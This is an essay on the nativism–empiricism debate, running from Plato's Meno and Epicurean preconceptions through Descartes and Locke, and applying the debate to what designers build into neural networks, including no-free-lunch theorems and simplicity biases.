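# Nativism and Empiricism: Which Relations Are Built In and Which Are Learned, in Minds and in Machines

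## What nativists and empiricists disagree about

Nativists and empiricists disagree about where concepts and knowledge come from. Nativists hold that important concepts, pieces of knowledge or specialised learning mechanisms belong to the mind's starting state, which is everything a learner has before its first experience. Empiricists hold that concepts and knowledge come from experience, through learning mechanisms that work across many subjects. The dispute goes back at least to Plato, whose nativism Aristotle opposed. Epicurus, a little later, traced general notions to repeated perception. John Locke took the empiricist side in the seventeenth century when he compared the mind to blank paper, and Noam Chomsky revived the nativist side in the twentieth, arguing that children are born with a faculty for grammar. For most of this history the dispute was about humans and other animals. It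 now also applies to machines that learn, because their builders have to decide what the starting state will contain.

Much of the argument concerns relations between things, such as one event causing another, a table supporting a cup, or two shapes being the same. Relations are hard for empiricists to explain because we don't obviously perceive them. The cup and the table each have a colour, but the supporting has none. In *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition*, a survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Cain counts this among the main problems for the strictest kind of empiricism, because a concept like cause is abstract and perception alone cannot detect what is abstract.

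### Rationalism and innateness

Nativism is a claim about psychology, about how a belief or concept got into the head, while rationalism in the older sense is the claim that reason can justify some beliefs without evidence from the senses. *In Defense of Nativism*, by the philosophers Margolis and Laurence (2013), uses two examples to show that a belief can fit one claim without fitting the other. A person could be born believing that humans have hands, and the belief would still need evidence to justify it. Mathematicians justify the incompleteness of arithmetic (roughly, that no workable list of axioms proves every arithmetical truth) by pure reasoning, but presumably no baby believes it. Confusingly, Margolis and Laurence later followed Chomsky in using "rationalism" as their name for nativism.

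In *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, the psychologist Marcus (2018) cites a count of more than two dozen senses of "innate", including "universal" and "biological", and settles on "acquired independently of learning". That sense suits this debate because nativists and empiricists disagree about what a learner already has when learning begins.

Some critics object to defining "innate" as "unlearned". If a pill gave people a command of Latin, their Latin would be unlearned, yet hardly anyone would call it innate. Ritchie, in *What's wrong with the minimal conception of innateness in cognitive science?*, replies that the word is needed in this debate only to separate what children learn from what they learn it with, and the pill belongs to neither. Another complaint is that nobody agrees on what learning is. Some definitions cover any change that the senses cause in a brain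 network, while others cover only the testing of hypotheses. Ritchie answers that some minimum conditions are enough, such as that learning takes input from the environment and follows a rule. This leaves some borderline cases, though probably not enough to be a serious problem. For machines, the matching term is "built in", meaning that a designer supplied the thing as part of the starting state, as evolution may have done for an animal.

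### What both sides accept

Nativists and empiricists both accept that people have innate traits and that they learn. Something has to explain why people learn about the world and rocks don't, as Margolis and Laurence put it, and that explanation can't rest entirely on learning. The philosopher Willard Quine, who was sceptical of innate ideas, remarked that even the behaviourist, who explains behaviour by conditioning, is "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms". Nativists also have theories of learning. A nativist about faces accepts that people learn each new face, but holds that they do it with a system separate from the one that handles other objects.

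Margolis and Laurence therefore locate the disagreement in the acquisition base, their term for the psychological mechanisms that explain all learning but are not themselves learned. Empiricists think it contains few mechanisms, all or nearly all of them domain-general, meaning that they serve many subjects. Nativists accept some of those and add many domain-specific ones, each serving a single subject such as grammar or number. The two positions are ends of a scale, and a person can be near one end on language and near the other on physics. Cain puts the view that perception and general learning suffice at one extreme, and "massive modularity", the view that the mind consists of many evolved, task-specific parts, at the other. Core knowledge, which falls between them, is the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's name for a few early systems that represent objects, agents, number, places and the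 like.

A domain is a subject matter. In *Making sense of domain specificity*, Margolis and Laurence (2023) suggest judging whether a mechanism is domain-specific by what it takes in, how it processes that input and what it puts out. Chomsky's proposed language faculty is specific in all three respects, because it takes in words and sentences, works with principles that apply only to grammar, and produces grammars. Specificity doesn't depend on the size of the domain, so a mechanism for physical objects in general is as specific as one for tools.

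They also separate the domain of a mechanism from its function. A mechanism that could only infer "Q" from "if P then Q" and "P" would have a very narrow function, but it would work on both physics and literary criticism. A built-in detector of sameness would be similar, since colours, tones and words can all be the same as one another. By the domain test alone, believing in such a detector does not make somebody a nativist. But Margolis and Laurence concede in a note that each extra mechanism of this kind makes a theory less empiricist, and Marcus (2022), in *5 myths about learning and innateness*, rejects the idea that a nativist must believe in domain-specific knowledge. The restatement works well for grammar but less well for very general relations, where the two camps can disagree over little more than a label.

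Nativists' best-known argument, the poverty of the stimulus, is that something must be innate if experience holds too little evidence to teach it. In one clear case, the ethologist Irenäus Eibl-Eibesfeldt raised squirrels alone and without solid objects to handle. When first given nuts, they went through the whole routine of digging, covering and patting, even on a floor where no hole was possible. Most cases are less clear. The nativist has to show that a general mechanism could not have reached the same result from the available evidence. Showing that a learner goes beyond the evidence isn't enough, because all generalisation does that. Critics usually answer that the evidence was richer, or the general mechanism stronger, than the nativist assumed.

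If a program with no built-in grammar learns grammar from text, then grammar can be learned from text. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Innateness and Language* points out that this doesn't show that children learn it that way, because the program may have advantages that children lack. The program's success also doesn't show whether an engineer would do better to build the grammar in.

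### What a designer can supply

Alan Turing hoped in 1950 that the child's brain would resemble a new notebook, with "rather little mechanism and lots of blank sheets", and so be easy to program. Most learning machines today are neural networks, which are programs made of many small units. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the output to the next units. The network's architecture is the plan of which units exist and how they connect. In the most common form of training, a separate procedure repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error in its output, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. So before training, the network has an architecture, a set of initial weights (often random), and a learning rule.

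Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, give a small example of how architecture and data each affect what a network learns. They trained networks with twelve units in one layer to reproduce the curve y = x². Each unit of the type they used can add at most one corner to the output, so the network draws a chain of straight lines with at most twelve corners, however much data it is trained on. When the researchers raised the number of training points from 5 to 150, the number of corners in use rose only from 10 to 12, but the error fell about eightfold. Nearly all of the improvement came from moving the corners to better places.

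Suppose now that a designer wants a network to tell whether two pictures show the same shape. There are several ways to supply the relation "same as":

- Write a rule: a line of ordinary code compares the two pictures and reports a match.
- Put it in the architecture, for instance by sending both pictures through one shared set of weights and subtracting the results. Identical pictures then give exactly zero, whatever the weights are.
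- Choose the initial weights so that the network already responds differently to matching and non-matching pairs. Later training can undo this.
- Choose the experience. The designer can collect labelled pairs, or generate them with a simulator, a program that computes how a scene would unfold.

The last of these doesn't change the starting state, so by the definitions above the network learns the relation. But the labels contain the designer's knowledge of what counts as "same", so "it learned this from data" is a weaker statement than it sounds. Rocha and colleagues go further about architecture, arguing that the known repairs for networks' failures outside their training range all work because a person programmed in the right structure beforehand. That may well be true of those repairs, but it doesn't rule out a future network finding such structure for itself.

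Marcus offers a formula for keeping track of all this:

cognition = f(*a*, *r*, *k*, *e*)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, the procedures a system starts with, including its learning rule. The letter *r* stands for innate representational formats, the forms in which the system can hold information, such as a grid or a tree. Innate knowledge, such as the rules of a game, is *k*, and experience is *e*. According to Marcus, a true blank slate would set *k* and *r* to zero, keep *a* to some minimum, such as a rule for adjusting weights, and leave the rest to *e*. The formula can't be used to calculate anything, because its terms have no units and *f* is unspecified, but it is a useful checklist. It also measures something different from the acquisition base, because Marcus lets *a*, *r* and *k* each be domain-specific or domain-general, so a machine could have a great deal built in without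 any of it being domain-specific.

Marcus attributes the blank-slate setting to Locke. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) objects that almost no influential empiricist held this view and that debating empiricism on those terms is unfair. Buckner defends a moderate empiricism, in which a mind may start with plenty of structure, including general capacities for learning abstract knowledge from the senses, but not with innate theories or concepts. On this reading, the successes of deep learning (training networks with many layers) make empiricism more plausible for humans as well as machines. *Empiricism in the foundations of cognition* (2023), however, concludes that deep learning does not strongly support empiricism. *Large Language Models and the Rationalist Empiricist Debate* (2024) considers the charge that language models vindicate nativists because they need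 built-in biases, and replies that this depends on the kind of empiricism in question. The reply seems right to the extent that a bias not specific to any subject would pose little problem for Buckner's view.

In *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, the philosopher Long (2024) applies the domain test to machines. A system is nativist if its initial state has domain-specific features, and empiricist if it has only domain-general ones. Long then asks whether nativism is the only possible route to human-level AI and, separately, whether it is the most practical one. Long argues that it is not the only route, because the case for necessity relies on poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments about children, and machines often get far more data than a child does. Evolution also counts against necessity, presumably because it produced human minds without a designer to build anything in.

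Long sees a trade-off on practicality but thinks the record favours empiricism. He relies on *The Bitter Lesson*, a 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which argues that researchers keep building in their own knowledge of a subject, gain in the short run, and then lose to general methods that use more computation. Sutton's examples include chess. Rogers (2026) doubts that the lesson carries over to language, because a game program can generate its own practice, while much of what a language model has to capture is human knowledge, which has to come from humans.

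### Why no learner starts from nothing

A designer has to build at least something into a learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate this with a learner that has to predict whether a bowl of oatmeal will be tasty from three yes/no features: whether it is hot, whether it is bright in colour and whether it smells. Each bowl can be written as three bits, so that 110 is hot, bright and odourless, and there are 2³ = 8 possible bowls. A complete rule classifies each of the eight bowls as tasty or not, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules.

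Suppose the learner has tried every bowl except 110 and 111, and disliked all six. Each tasting eliminates half of the remaining rules, so four are left.

| Rule that still fits | Is 110 tasty? | Is 111 tasty? |
|---|---|---|
| No bowl is tasty | no | no |
| Tasty if hot, bright and smelly | no | yes |
| Tasty if hot, bright and odourless | yes | no |
| Tasty if hot and bright | yes | yes |

For each untried bowl, two of the rules give yes and two give no. A seventh tasting would not help with the eighth bowl, because the two remaining rules would still give different answers for it. If a learner expects 111 to be nasty because everything else was, it is using an inductive bias as well as the data. An inductive bias is whatever makes a learner prefer one generalisation over another when both fit the data equally well.

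The no-free-lunch theorem extends this. Whatever a learner predicts for the two untried bowls, it will be right about both under one of the four rules, right about one under two of them, and wrong about both under the last. Every learner therefore has an average error of one half, the same as guessing by coin flip. David Wolpert's *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms* (1996) shows more generally that, for any two learning algorithms, there are, loosely speaking, as many possible truths on which the first does better on unseen cases as truths on which the second does. This holds even if the first is cross-validation, the standard practice of testing candidate methods on held-back data and keeping the best, and the second keeps the worst. Wolpert had already concluded in an earlier paper, *On the Connection between In-sample Testing and Generalization Error*, that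 anyone who fits a rule to data and trusts it on new cases is relying on an assumption about the physical universe.

Marcus correctly takes the theorem to show that *a* can never be zero. Wolpert's further interpretation, that all algorithms are equivalent on average, is more doubtful. The average gives every possible truth the same weight, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that this amounts to assuming a universe in which past cases carry no information about new ones. Nobody has justified that assumption. A weaker result holds without it and is enough to refute the blank slate. For any algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well.

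Neither version implies that the bias has to be domain-specific. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, argue that a general preference for simplicity can work across many subjects. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the data. A tiny program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones. A typical random string of a million bits needs a program about as long as itself, and fewer than one string in half a million can be shortened by even twenty bits. Averaging over all possible data therefore mostly means averaging over noise, whereas real data compress well.

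The same researchers formatted tables of data on subjects such as airline delays as images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks generalised to new rows, although the tables had no spatial structure. Even untrained language models with random weights gave higher probability to simple sequences. In the oatmeal case, a learner that prefers simplicity would choose "no bowl is tasty" even without any knowledge of oatmeal.

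Which program is shortest, though, depends on the language it is written in. If the learner has a single symbol for "hot and bright", the fourth rule in the table becomes nearly as short as the first. The choice of language hardly matters with a lot of data but can decide the outcome with a little, and a nativist can fairly point out that the language is part of the starting state. The airline tables don't settle this either, because they show only that a general bias beats guessing. They don't show how many examples it needs to arrive at a particular relation, such as cause or sameness, or whether a child ever gets that many.

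## Plato's slave boy and Epicurus's preconceptions

Plato made the first known case for nativism in the *Meno*, a dialogue from about 385 BC. Meno, a young aristocrat from Thessaly, tries three times to define virtue, and each time Socrates finds a contradiction in the answer. Meno then asks how Socrates can look for virtue without knowing what it is, and how he would recognise it if he found it. Socrates restates this objection as a dilemma, which philosophers call Meno's paradox. We can't learn what we already know, because there is nothing left to learn, and we can't learn what we don't know, because we wouldn't recognise it.

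The paradox is easy to answer when someone is looking for lost keys and knows what keys look like, but harder when they are looking for a definition, because they lack the description that would identify the thing. According to *Plato*, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on the dialogue, Socrates replies that people can be somewhere between complete knowledge and pure ignorance, for instance when they have forgotten something but could still recall it. He suggests that the soul learned things in earlier lives and then forgot them, so what we call learning is really recollection.

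### The geometry lesson

Meno asks for proof, and Socrates calls over one of Meno's slaves, a boy who has never studied geometry. Socrates draws a square with 2-foot sides and an area of 4 square feet, then asks the boy how long the sides of a square with twice that area would be.

The boy first answers that the side must double too. But a side of 4 gives an area of 16, which is four times the original. He then tries 3, which gives an area of 9, and admits that he doesn't know. Socrates adds three equal squares to the original to make a large square with an area of 16. He then draws a diagonal across each of the four squares, and the diagonals enclose a tilted square in the middle. Each diagonal cuts its square in half. The tilted square contains four of these halves and the original contains two, so the tilted square has twice the area, which is 8. The side the boy was looking for is therefore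 the diagonal of the original square. Its length is √8, or about 2.83. No whole number or fraction equals this exactly, so the boy could not have found it by guessing such lengths.

Socrates insists that he has only asked questions. Nobody taught the boy geometry in this life, yet he gave the right answers. Socrates concludes that the boy already had these answers in him as true beliefs, which further questioning could turn into knowledge, and that he must have had them before he was born. Socrates won't vouch for the details of this theory, but he recommends it to Meno because it encourages people to keep inquiring.

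The obvious objection is that Socrates's questions give the boy the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* reports that, largely for this reason, philosophers have admired the lesson as teaching but have not treated it as a serious defence of nativism. The objection has considerable merit, because Socrates draws the diagonals, which the boy never proposes, and in the last stretch the boy mostly agrees or counts. The boy also relies on things he has presumably learned, such as Greek and a little arithmetic.

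The objection doesn't explain everything, though. The boy can count the halves and see for himself that the diagonal is the right answer, whereas he could only have taken Socrates's word for the distance to Thessaly. He also drops two answers of his own when he sees that they give the wrong areas. So the boy already has an ability to follow a proof, but Plato needs much more than that. An empiricist can allow a general capacity for reasoning in the starting state, as long as it contains no theorems about squares. Empiricists may find it harder to answer the question Leibniz later drew from the lesson, of how a few squares scratched in the dirt could teach anyone what must be true of every square.

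Plato claims that the boy is recalling forgotten knowledge from an earlier life. He could have made the less extravagant claim that people are born with a disposition to form certain beliefs, or with knowledge they have never been aware of. Scott argues in *Innatism and the Stoa* that neither would have satisfied him, because in the *Meno* knowing something means having worked it through for yourself, as someone who has travelled the road to Larissa knows the way and someone who consults a guide does not. A mere disposition isn't knowledge by this standard, and nobody can have worked through something they were never aware of. So if the boy has knowledge in him, he must once have been conscious of it.

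This makes Plato's reasoning more consistent than it first appears, but moves the paradox to an earlier life. If the soul once learned geometry without recollecting it, then not all learning is recollection, and we still need to explain how the soul recognised the right answer the first time. If the soul always knew geometry, the theory doesn't explain where that knowledge came from.

### Equal sticks

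Plato returned to recollection in the *Phaedo*, which is set on the day of Socrates's death. This time the argument is about a relation, equality, and it goes roughly as follows:

1. We know what equality is, and we call pairs of sticks or stones equal.
2. The same two sticks can seem equal to one person and unequal to another, but equality itself never seems to be inequality. So equality is not the same thing as any pair of equal sticks.
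3. When we see such a pair, we think of equality and judge that the sticks fall short of it. No pair that we see is perfectly equal.
4. Nobody can judge that something falls short of a standard without already knowing the standard.
5. We have used our senses since birth, and have been making such comparisons for as long as we have used them.
6. So we knew the standard before we were born, and the sticks only remind us of it.

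This is an early poverty-of-the-stimulus argument, based on the claim that the senses do not supply a perfect example of equality. Plato does give experience a role, since we need to see the sticks for equality to come to mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the argument less than compelling, partly because its exact structure is unclear. The argument also depends on Plato's theory of forms, according to which Equality exists apart from all equal things, and the content of that theory is uncertain.

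The fifth step is probably the weakest. Babies can see from birth, but it doesn't follow that they judge from birth that sticks fall short of perfect equality. A child might learn what "equal" means in its first few years and only later notice that real sticks are not exactly equal. The third step is doubtful too. A carpenter who calls two planks equal means that they are close enough for the job, and needn't be comparing them with a perfect standard. If only people who have done some geometry make that comparison, they may have learned the standard from geometry.

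One can also accept the fourth step but deny that the standard had to come from a perfect example. Suppose someone lays pairs of sticks side by side and sees that one stick extends far past the other in some pairs, a little in others, and hardly at all in the rest. They can then imagine a pair in which neither extends past the other. A nativist may reply that ranking the pairs by how nearly equal they are already uses the idea of equality. But the ranking seems to need only the ability to see which stick is longer and how far it extends past the other. This leaves open whether the ability to compare is itself built in, and experiments with newly hatched ducklings have some bearing on that question.

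Plato's student Aristotle rejected recollection because he didn't accept that perception is too poor to teach us the forms of things. For Aristotle, a thing's form is part of it and doesn't exist apart from it, and when we perceive the thing we receive its form without its matter. The end of the *Posterior Analytics* describes how general knowledge develops from perception. Perception leaves memories, many memories of the same thing make up experience, and from experience comes a universal that has "come to rest" in the soul, from which skill and science begin. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy nevertheless expresses reservations about placing him at the head of the empiricists, since his account of perception is much richer than theirs. If we can perceive what it is to be a horse, as well as a brown shape, we have less need of innate ideas.

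### What Epicurus put in place of recollection

Epicurus, who died in about 270 BC, agreed with Plato that every inquiry needs some prior knowledge, but held that people get it through their senses and in this life. The book in which he explained this is lost, and the fullest summary is in *Vitae philosophorum* by the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius (translated by R. D. Hicks in 1925). Epicurus called this prior knowledge *prolepsis*, or preconception. It is a general notion stored in the mind, which Diogenes describes as "a recollection of an external object often presented". When somebody says "man", the hearer immediately thinks of the shape of a man because he or she has seen many men before.

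Suppose something is standing in a distant field and we wonder whether it is a horse or a cow. We couldn't ask the question unless we had learned what horses and cows look like. When the animal comes closer, we recognise the answer because it fits one of the two shapes. This account deals with both halves of Meno's question, and Tsouna (2016), in *Epicurean Preconceptions*, calls it a thoroughly empiricist answer to the paradox.

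Plutarch, a later follower of Plato, objected that if our preconceptions are already fully worked out, we have no need to search, and if they aren't, it is unclear how we could search for anything beyond them. Jean-Baptiste Gourinat quotes the objection in a chapter of Masi, Morel and Verde's *Epicureanism and Scientific Debates*. The first half seems right, but the second doesn't follow. A rough outline can be enough to pick out a horse while leaving almost everything about horses to be discovered. Epicurus's answer is less convincing for the slave boy's problem. Having seen many squares might suggest that the square on the diagonal is about twice as big as the original, but not that it has to be exactly twice as big.

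Epicurus believed that everything consists of atoms and empty space, and that objects constantly give off thin films of atoms that keep the object's shape. We see when these films enter the eye. No surviving text explains exactly how a preconception forms from them, but Tsouna infers that similar images pile up until they leave an outline of what they have in common, much as a composite photograph of many faces brings out their shared features. Diogenes of Oinoanda, an Epicurean of the second century AD, adds that the first images open up passages in us, so that the mind can call up a likeness when the object is no longer there.

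In a more recent chapter, *Epicureans on Preconceptions and Other Concepts*, Betegh and Tsouna argue that the process must involve more than piling up images. Something has to sort the images by kind before stacking them, then filter out whatever varies between them. The preconception of a human being keeps the characteristic shape and the signs of life, which distinguish a person from a statue, but drops height and hair colour. The preconception of a body keeps extension in three dimensions and resistance to touch, but no particular size or colour. Betegh and Tsouna suppose that this happens automatically, because of how humans are made, and without help from reason.

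If they are right, Epicurus has to put more into the mind's starting state than the slogan that everything comes from the senses suggests. To sort images by kind, the mind must treat some of them as more alike than others before it has any preconceptions. Quine made the same point about conditioning, in a passage that Scott quotes. A learner rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond more readily to a pink ellipse than to a blue triangle. Without some innate standard of similarity, no habit could form, since every new stimulus would be as much like the first as any other. Quine didn't think that this counted against empiricism, and by the domain test it doesn't. But Epicurus's account of how we acquire "horse" and "cow" assumes that we can already detect one relation, likeness.

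### Preconceptions as a test of truth

Epicurus recognised three criteria of truth: sensations, preconceptions, and feelings of pleasure and pain. In a letter to his follower Herodotus, which Diogenes Laertius copied out in full, he explains why the criteria must include something like preconceptions. We must be able to see the primary meaning of each word without proof. Otherwise our proofs will go on for ever, each resting on another, or our words will be empty. Most scholars take these primary meanings to be preconceptions.

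An opinion, unlike a preconception, can turn out false. The Epicureans' usual example was a tower that looks round from a distance and square from close by, where it is sensible to wait until we are near before judging its shape. Preconceptions help to decide whether an opinion is true. A law is just if it fits the preconception of justice. For Epicurus, that preconception includes being useful to the community, so a law that stops being useful stops being just. The method also applies to things that nobody can observe. The preconception of a body includes having a definite size, so Epicurus concluded that a body cannot contain infinitely many parts that each have some size.

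Scholars disagree about why we should trust preconceptions. Tsouna argues that preconceptions inherit their reliability from sensation. In her view, they form passively, without interpretation by the mind, so nothing can introduce a mistake. Pierre-Marie Morel and others hold that a preconception also includes the mind's active focusing on its content. Tsouna replies that a criterion that depended on a further mental act would not be an independent test of truth. Her case has some textual support, but the sorting and filtering that she and Betegh later described make it harder to defend, because even an automatic process can make mistakes. Someone who had seen many whales and sharks, for instance, might well classify them as one kind.

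Horse, cow and human being are the best-documented examples of preconceptions. Tsouna adds justice, utility, truth, moral responsibility, gods and atoms, and proposes that several of these come from experience. Justice would come from witnessing many just acts, responsibility from witnessing praise and blame, and the constant motion of atoms from watching specks of dust move in a beam of light. Betegh and Tsouna are more cautious and think there were many fewer preconceptions than concepts, though they accept value terms and some abstract notions, and mention cause as a candidate scholars have proposed.

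The theory has the most trouble explaining the abstract examples. Two horses share an outline, but repaying a loan and dividing food fairly don't look alike. To group both as "just", a person has to know in what respect to compare them, which comes close to already having the concept. An Epicurean could answer that just acts have similar effects, and that people notice through pleasure and pain whether an effect is useful to them. That may work for justice, but it is harder to see what would play the same role for the concept of cause.

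The Epicureans also held that the mind can form concepts by changing what experience has given it. For example, we can think of a Cyclops by enlarging an ordinary man, and of a mixed creature by combining parts of others. These concepts are less trustworthy, because reasoning contributes to them and can go wrong. But an empiricist can use this process to reply to the *Phaedo*, since shrinking the difference between two sticks to nothing is the same kind of operation as enlarging a man into a giant.

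### Cicero's word "innata"

Epicurus held that everyone has a preconception of the gods as indestructible and perfectly happy. Gods are a problem for his theory because people never meet them in the way they meet horses. In Cicero's dialogue *On the Nature of the Gods*, the Epicurean speaker Velleius makes the problem worse. He argues that nature has stamped the idea of the gods on every mind without any teaching, that we have "implanted, or rather innate" knowledge of them (*insitas vel potius innatas*), and that what everyone naturally agrees on must be true. Taken literally, this would make Epicurus a nativist about the gods.

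David Sedley takes Velleius to be a reliable witness. On Sedley's reading, as Tsouna summarises it, humans are born with a predisposition to picture eternal and blessed beings. Experience only activates this predisposition, through stray films of atoms that drift into the mind, mostly during sleep. These films need not come from real gods, so the gods may be ideals that people construct. Gourinat, in Masi and colleagues, lists Sedley among the strongest advocates of literal innateness, though the view Tsouna describes is milder, since the predisposition still needs experience to activate it.

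Tsouna doubts that the word "innate" tells us much about Epicurus. No other ancient source calls the preconception of the gods innate. The word also occurs where Velleius seems to be arguing for himself, between two passages that credit Epicurus by name. Cicero, who had no sympathy for Epicurean theology, may have changed "implanted" to "innate" for his own purposes. Tsouna thinks that if Epicurus did accept the word, he would have accepted it for every preconception. On this reading, we are made so that we form the idea of a horse if there are horses around, and of gold if there is gold. The idea of the gods is universal only because the conditions for forming it are always present, wherever a person lives, since the mind grasps gods directly and not through the eyes.

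A third account relies on the later sceptic Sextus Empiricus, who reports Epicurus's view that people first came to believe in gods because of dreams and the sight of the heavens. They then imagined a man's happiness and long life extended without limit, much as they imagined a Cyclops by enlarging a man. Gourinat points out that if this describes the preconception, then the preconception is consistent with Epicurus's empiricism. But it would also be a doubtful criterion of truth, because dreams are an odd foundation for certainty and Epicurus himself warned against false suppositions about the gods. Tsouna argues that a similar story in the Epicurean poet Lucretius explains the origin of superstition, not of the true preconception.

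Scott distinguishes a bare capacity to form whatever ideas experience suggests from a predisposition to form certain ideas whatever the experience. Only someone who posits the predisposition is a nativist in an interesting sense. Sedley thinks Epicurus posits one for the idea of the gods, while Tsouna thinks he posits only a general capacity that happens to receive the same input everywhere. Tsouna's reading seems safer, because the case for making the gods an exception depends on one speech by an unsympathetic author. But it needs an explanation of where everyone's impressions of the gods come from, which is easy to give only if there really are gods to send them.

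The evidence about the Stoics, the Epicureans' rivals, is divided in a similar way. About two generations after Epicurus, the third leader of the Stoics, Chrysippus, adopted preconceptions as a criterion of truth. According to the ancient compiler Aetius, the Stoics compared a newborn's mind to a sheet of paper ready for writing. They held that perceptions leave memories on it, that similar memories add up to experience, and that some notions then form naturally and others through teaching. The natural ones are the preconceptions, and by age seven a child has enough of them to count as rational.

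This theory is about as empiricist as any from antiquity. Yet Plutarch reports that the Stoics traced ideas of good and evil to principles within us, and ideas of hot and cold or black and white to things outside us. He also reports that Chrysippus called moral preconceptions inborn. Scott observes that Plutarch elsewhere draws the same contrast between the sea, whose warmth is its own, and other liquids, which are warmed from outside. On that reading, anyone will form the idea of good, whatever their experience, while forming the idea of black depends on what a person happens to see.

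## Descartes's wax, Locke's blank paper and Leibniz's marble

Aristotle had little need for innate ideas, because he held that the form of a thing passes into the mind of whoever perceives it. Seventeenth-century physics ruled this out. In the new account, light bounces off a horse and causes motions in the eye, which cause motions in the brain, and somehow we see a horse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the revival of nativism to this change. If only motions reach the senses, something else has to explain why we think of the world as made of lasting objects that act on one another. René Descartes thought that much of the explanation lay in the mind itself.

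### The melting wax

In the second of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes considers a piece of wax fresh from the hive. It still tastes of honey and smells of flowers. It has a certain colour, shape and size, it is hard and cold, and it makes a sound when he taps it. When he moves it close to the fire, the taste and smell disappear, the colour changes, and the wax loses its shape, expands, melts and becomes almost too hot to touch. It no longer makes a sound when he taps it. Yet everyone would agree that it is the same wax.

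All the qualities Descartes sensed in the wax have changed, so none of them can be what he understood clearly about it. What remains is something extended (it takes up space), flexible and changeable. He doesn't think he can know this by imagining it (forming mental pictures) either, because he understands that the wax could take more shapes than he could picture. He concludes that he grasps what the wax is with his intellect alone. Similarly, when he looks out of the window at people crossing the street, he sees only hats and coats, which might be covering machines, but he judges that they are people.

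The argument shows that thinking of the wax as one thing is different from having a particular set of sensations, but not that we couldn't have learned the idea from sensations. Although the wax lost its first shape, it always had some shape that Descartes could see. An empiricist can say that we get the idea of extension by ignoring the differences between such shapes, much as the Epicurean preconception of a body leaves out any particular size or colour. Descartes's judgment that it was the same wax also seems to depend on his having watched it melt gradually in one place. If he had left the room and come back to a puddle, he might reasonably have wondered whether someone had swapped it. The empiricist still has to explain why we take gradual change in one place as a sign of a single lasting thing, and experiments with infants have some bearing on this question.

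As the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, Descartes wrote the passage more to weaken our trust in the senses than to defend innateness. He defended innateness more directly in a reply to the philosopher Pierre Gassendi. He argued that even the straightest lines are wavy under a magnifying glass, so a drawing can't have taught a child what a true triangle is. The child must already have the idea, and the drawing brings it to mind. This is very close to Plato's argument about equal sticks and has the same weaknesses. Descartes added that a few strokes of ink can make us think of a man's face only because we already know faces by other means. But we presumably know them from seeing people, so the comparison supports only the claim that the idea came before the drawing.

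### A disease that runs in families

Henricus Regius, a Dutch professor of medicine and former follower of Descartes, argued that the mind needs no innate ideas because its power of thinking is enough. Descartes replied in *Notes Against a Program* (1647) that they disagreed only about words. He had never meant that innate ideas were separate from the power of thinking. He called some of his thoughts "innate" to distinguish them from those that came from outside objects or from his own will. In the same sense, he wrote, we call gout innate in some families because their babies are born with a disposition to develop it, even though they don't suffer from it in the womb.

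The comparison is helpful because a disposition to gout is more than the ability to fall ill, which everyone has. People from gouty families develop gout on a diet that leaves their neighbours healthy, and nothing in the diet resembles gout. Similarly, to show that an idea is innate in this sense, Descartes would need evidence that people form it after experiences that would not be enough for a learner without the disposition, and he doesn't provide any.

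In the same work he defends a much more radical view, that all our ideas are innate. He reasons that the senses pass on only motions, and that no motion resembles the experience of red or of pain, so the mind must produce these ideas itself when the motions prompt it. This view is hard to reconcile with the *Meditations*, where he divides ideas into those that are innate, those that come from outside and those he has made up. It also makes nativism less interesting. If the idea of red is as innate as the idea of a triangle, calling an idea innate no longer implies that the senses provide too little to teach it. An empiricist could agree that our constitution determines what red looks like to us.

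### Locke's case against innate principles

Locke begins *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) by attacking innate principles, meaning general truths that God or nature has supposedly stamped on every mind. He concentrates on the two that he thinks have the best claim to be innate: that whatever is, is, and that nothing can both be and not be. His opponents said that everybody accepts such principles, and inferred that we are born with them. Locke answers that universal agreement would prove nothing if people could have reached it in some other way. He also denies that everybody does agree, since young children and many adults have never thought of either principle. He thinks it is close to a contradiction to say that a truth is imprinted on a mind that has never noticed it.

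Locke then considers several ways of rescuing the claim:

- People might assent to the principles when they begin to reason. But children reason about many things long before they think about whether something can both be and not be. Even if the two did happen together, this wouldn't show where the principles came from.
- Reason might be what discovers the principles in us. In that case all the theorems of mathematics are innate too, since reason discovers them as well.
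- People might assent as soon as they hear the principles and understand the words. But they assent just as quickly to "sweetness is not bitterness", which contains ideas that we get from tasting things. A proposition can't be innate, Locke argues, unless the ideas in it are.

As a last resort, Locke's opponents say that we are born only with a capacity to know these truths: "The capacity, they say, is innate, the knowledge acquired." Locke replies that nobody has ever denied this. We have a capacity to know every truth that we come to know, so by this standard all of them are innate. His opponents can't require innate truths to be conscious, because children are not conscious of these truths. But if a capacity is enough, calling a truth innate no longer distinguishes it from one we learn.

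Locke thinks moral principles have an even weaker claim to being innate. We can sensibly ask why we should treat others as we would like them to treat us, but it would be ridiculous to ask why a thing can't both be and not be. Whole societies have left unwanted infants to die and felt no remorse. He accepts that nature has given us a desire for happiness and an aversion to misery, but he counts these as inclinations, not knowledge.

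### Building an idea from experience

If knowledge is not innate, people must get it some other way, and Locke spends most of the *Essay* explaining how. He asks us to suppose that the mind is at first "white paper, void of all characters". He argues that all its ideas then come from sensation and from reflection, which is the mind's awareness of its own activities, such as doubting and willing. The senses let in particular ideas, memory keeps them, and the mind gives them names. Later the mind abstracts from them, keeping what several ideas share and ignoring the rest. So Locke's paper is blank only in that it contains no ideas, and the mind starts with the abilities to remember, compare, combine and abstract.

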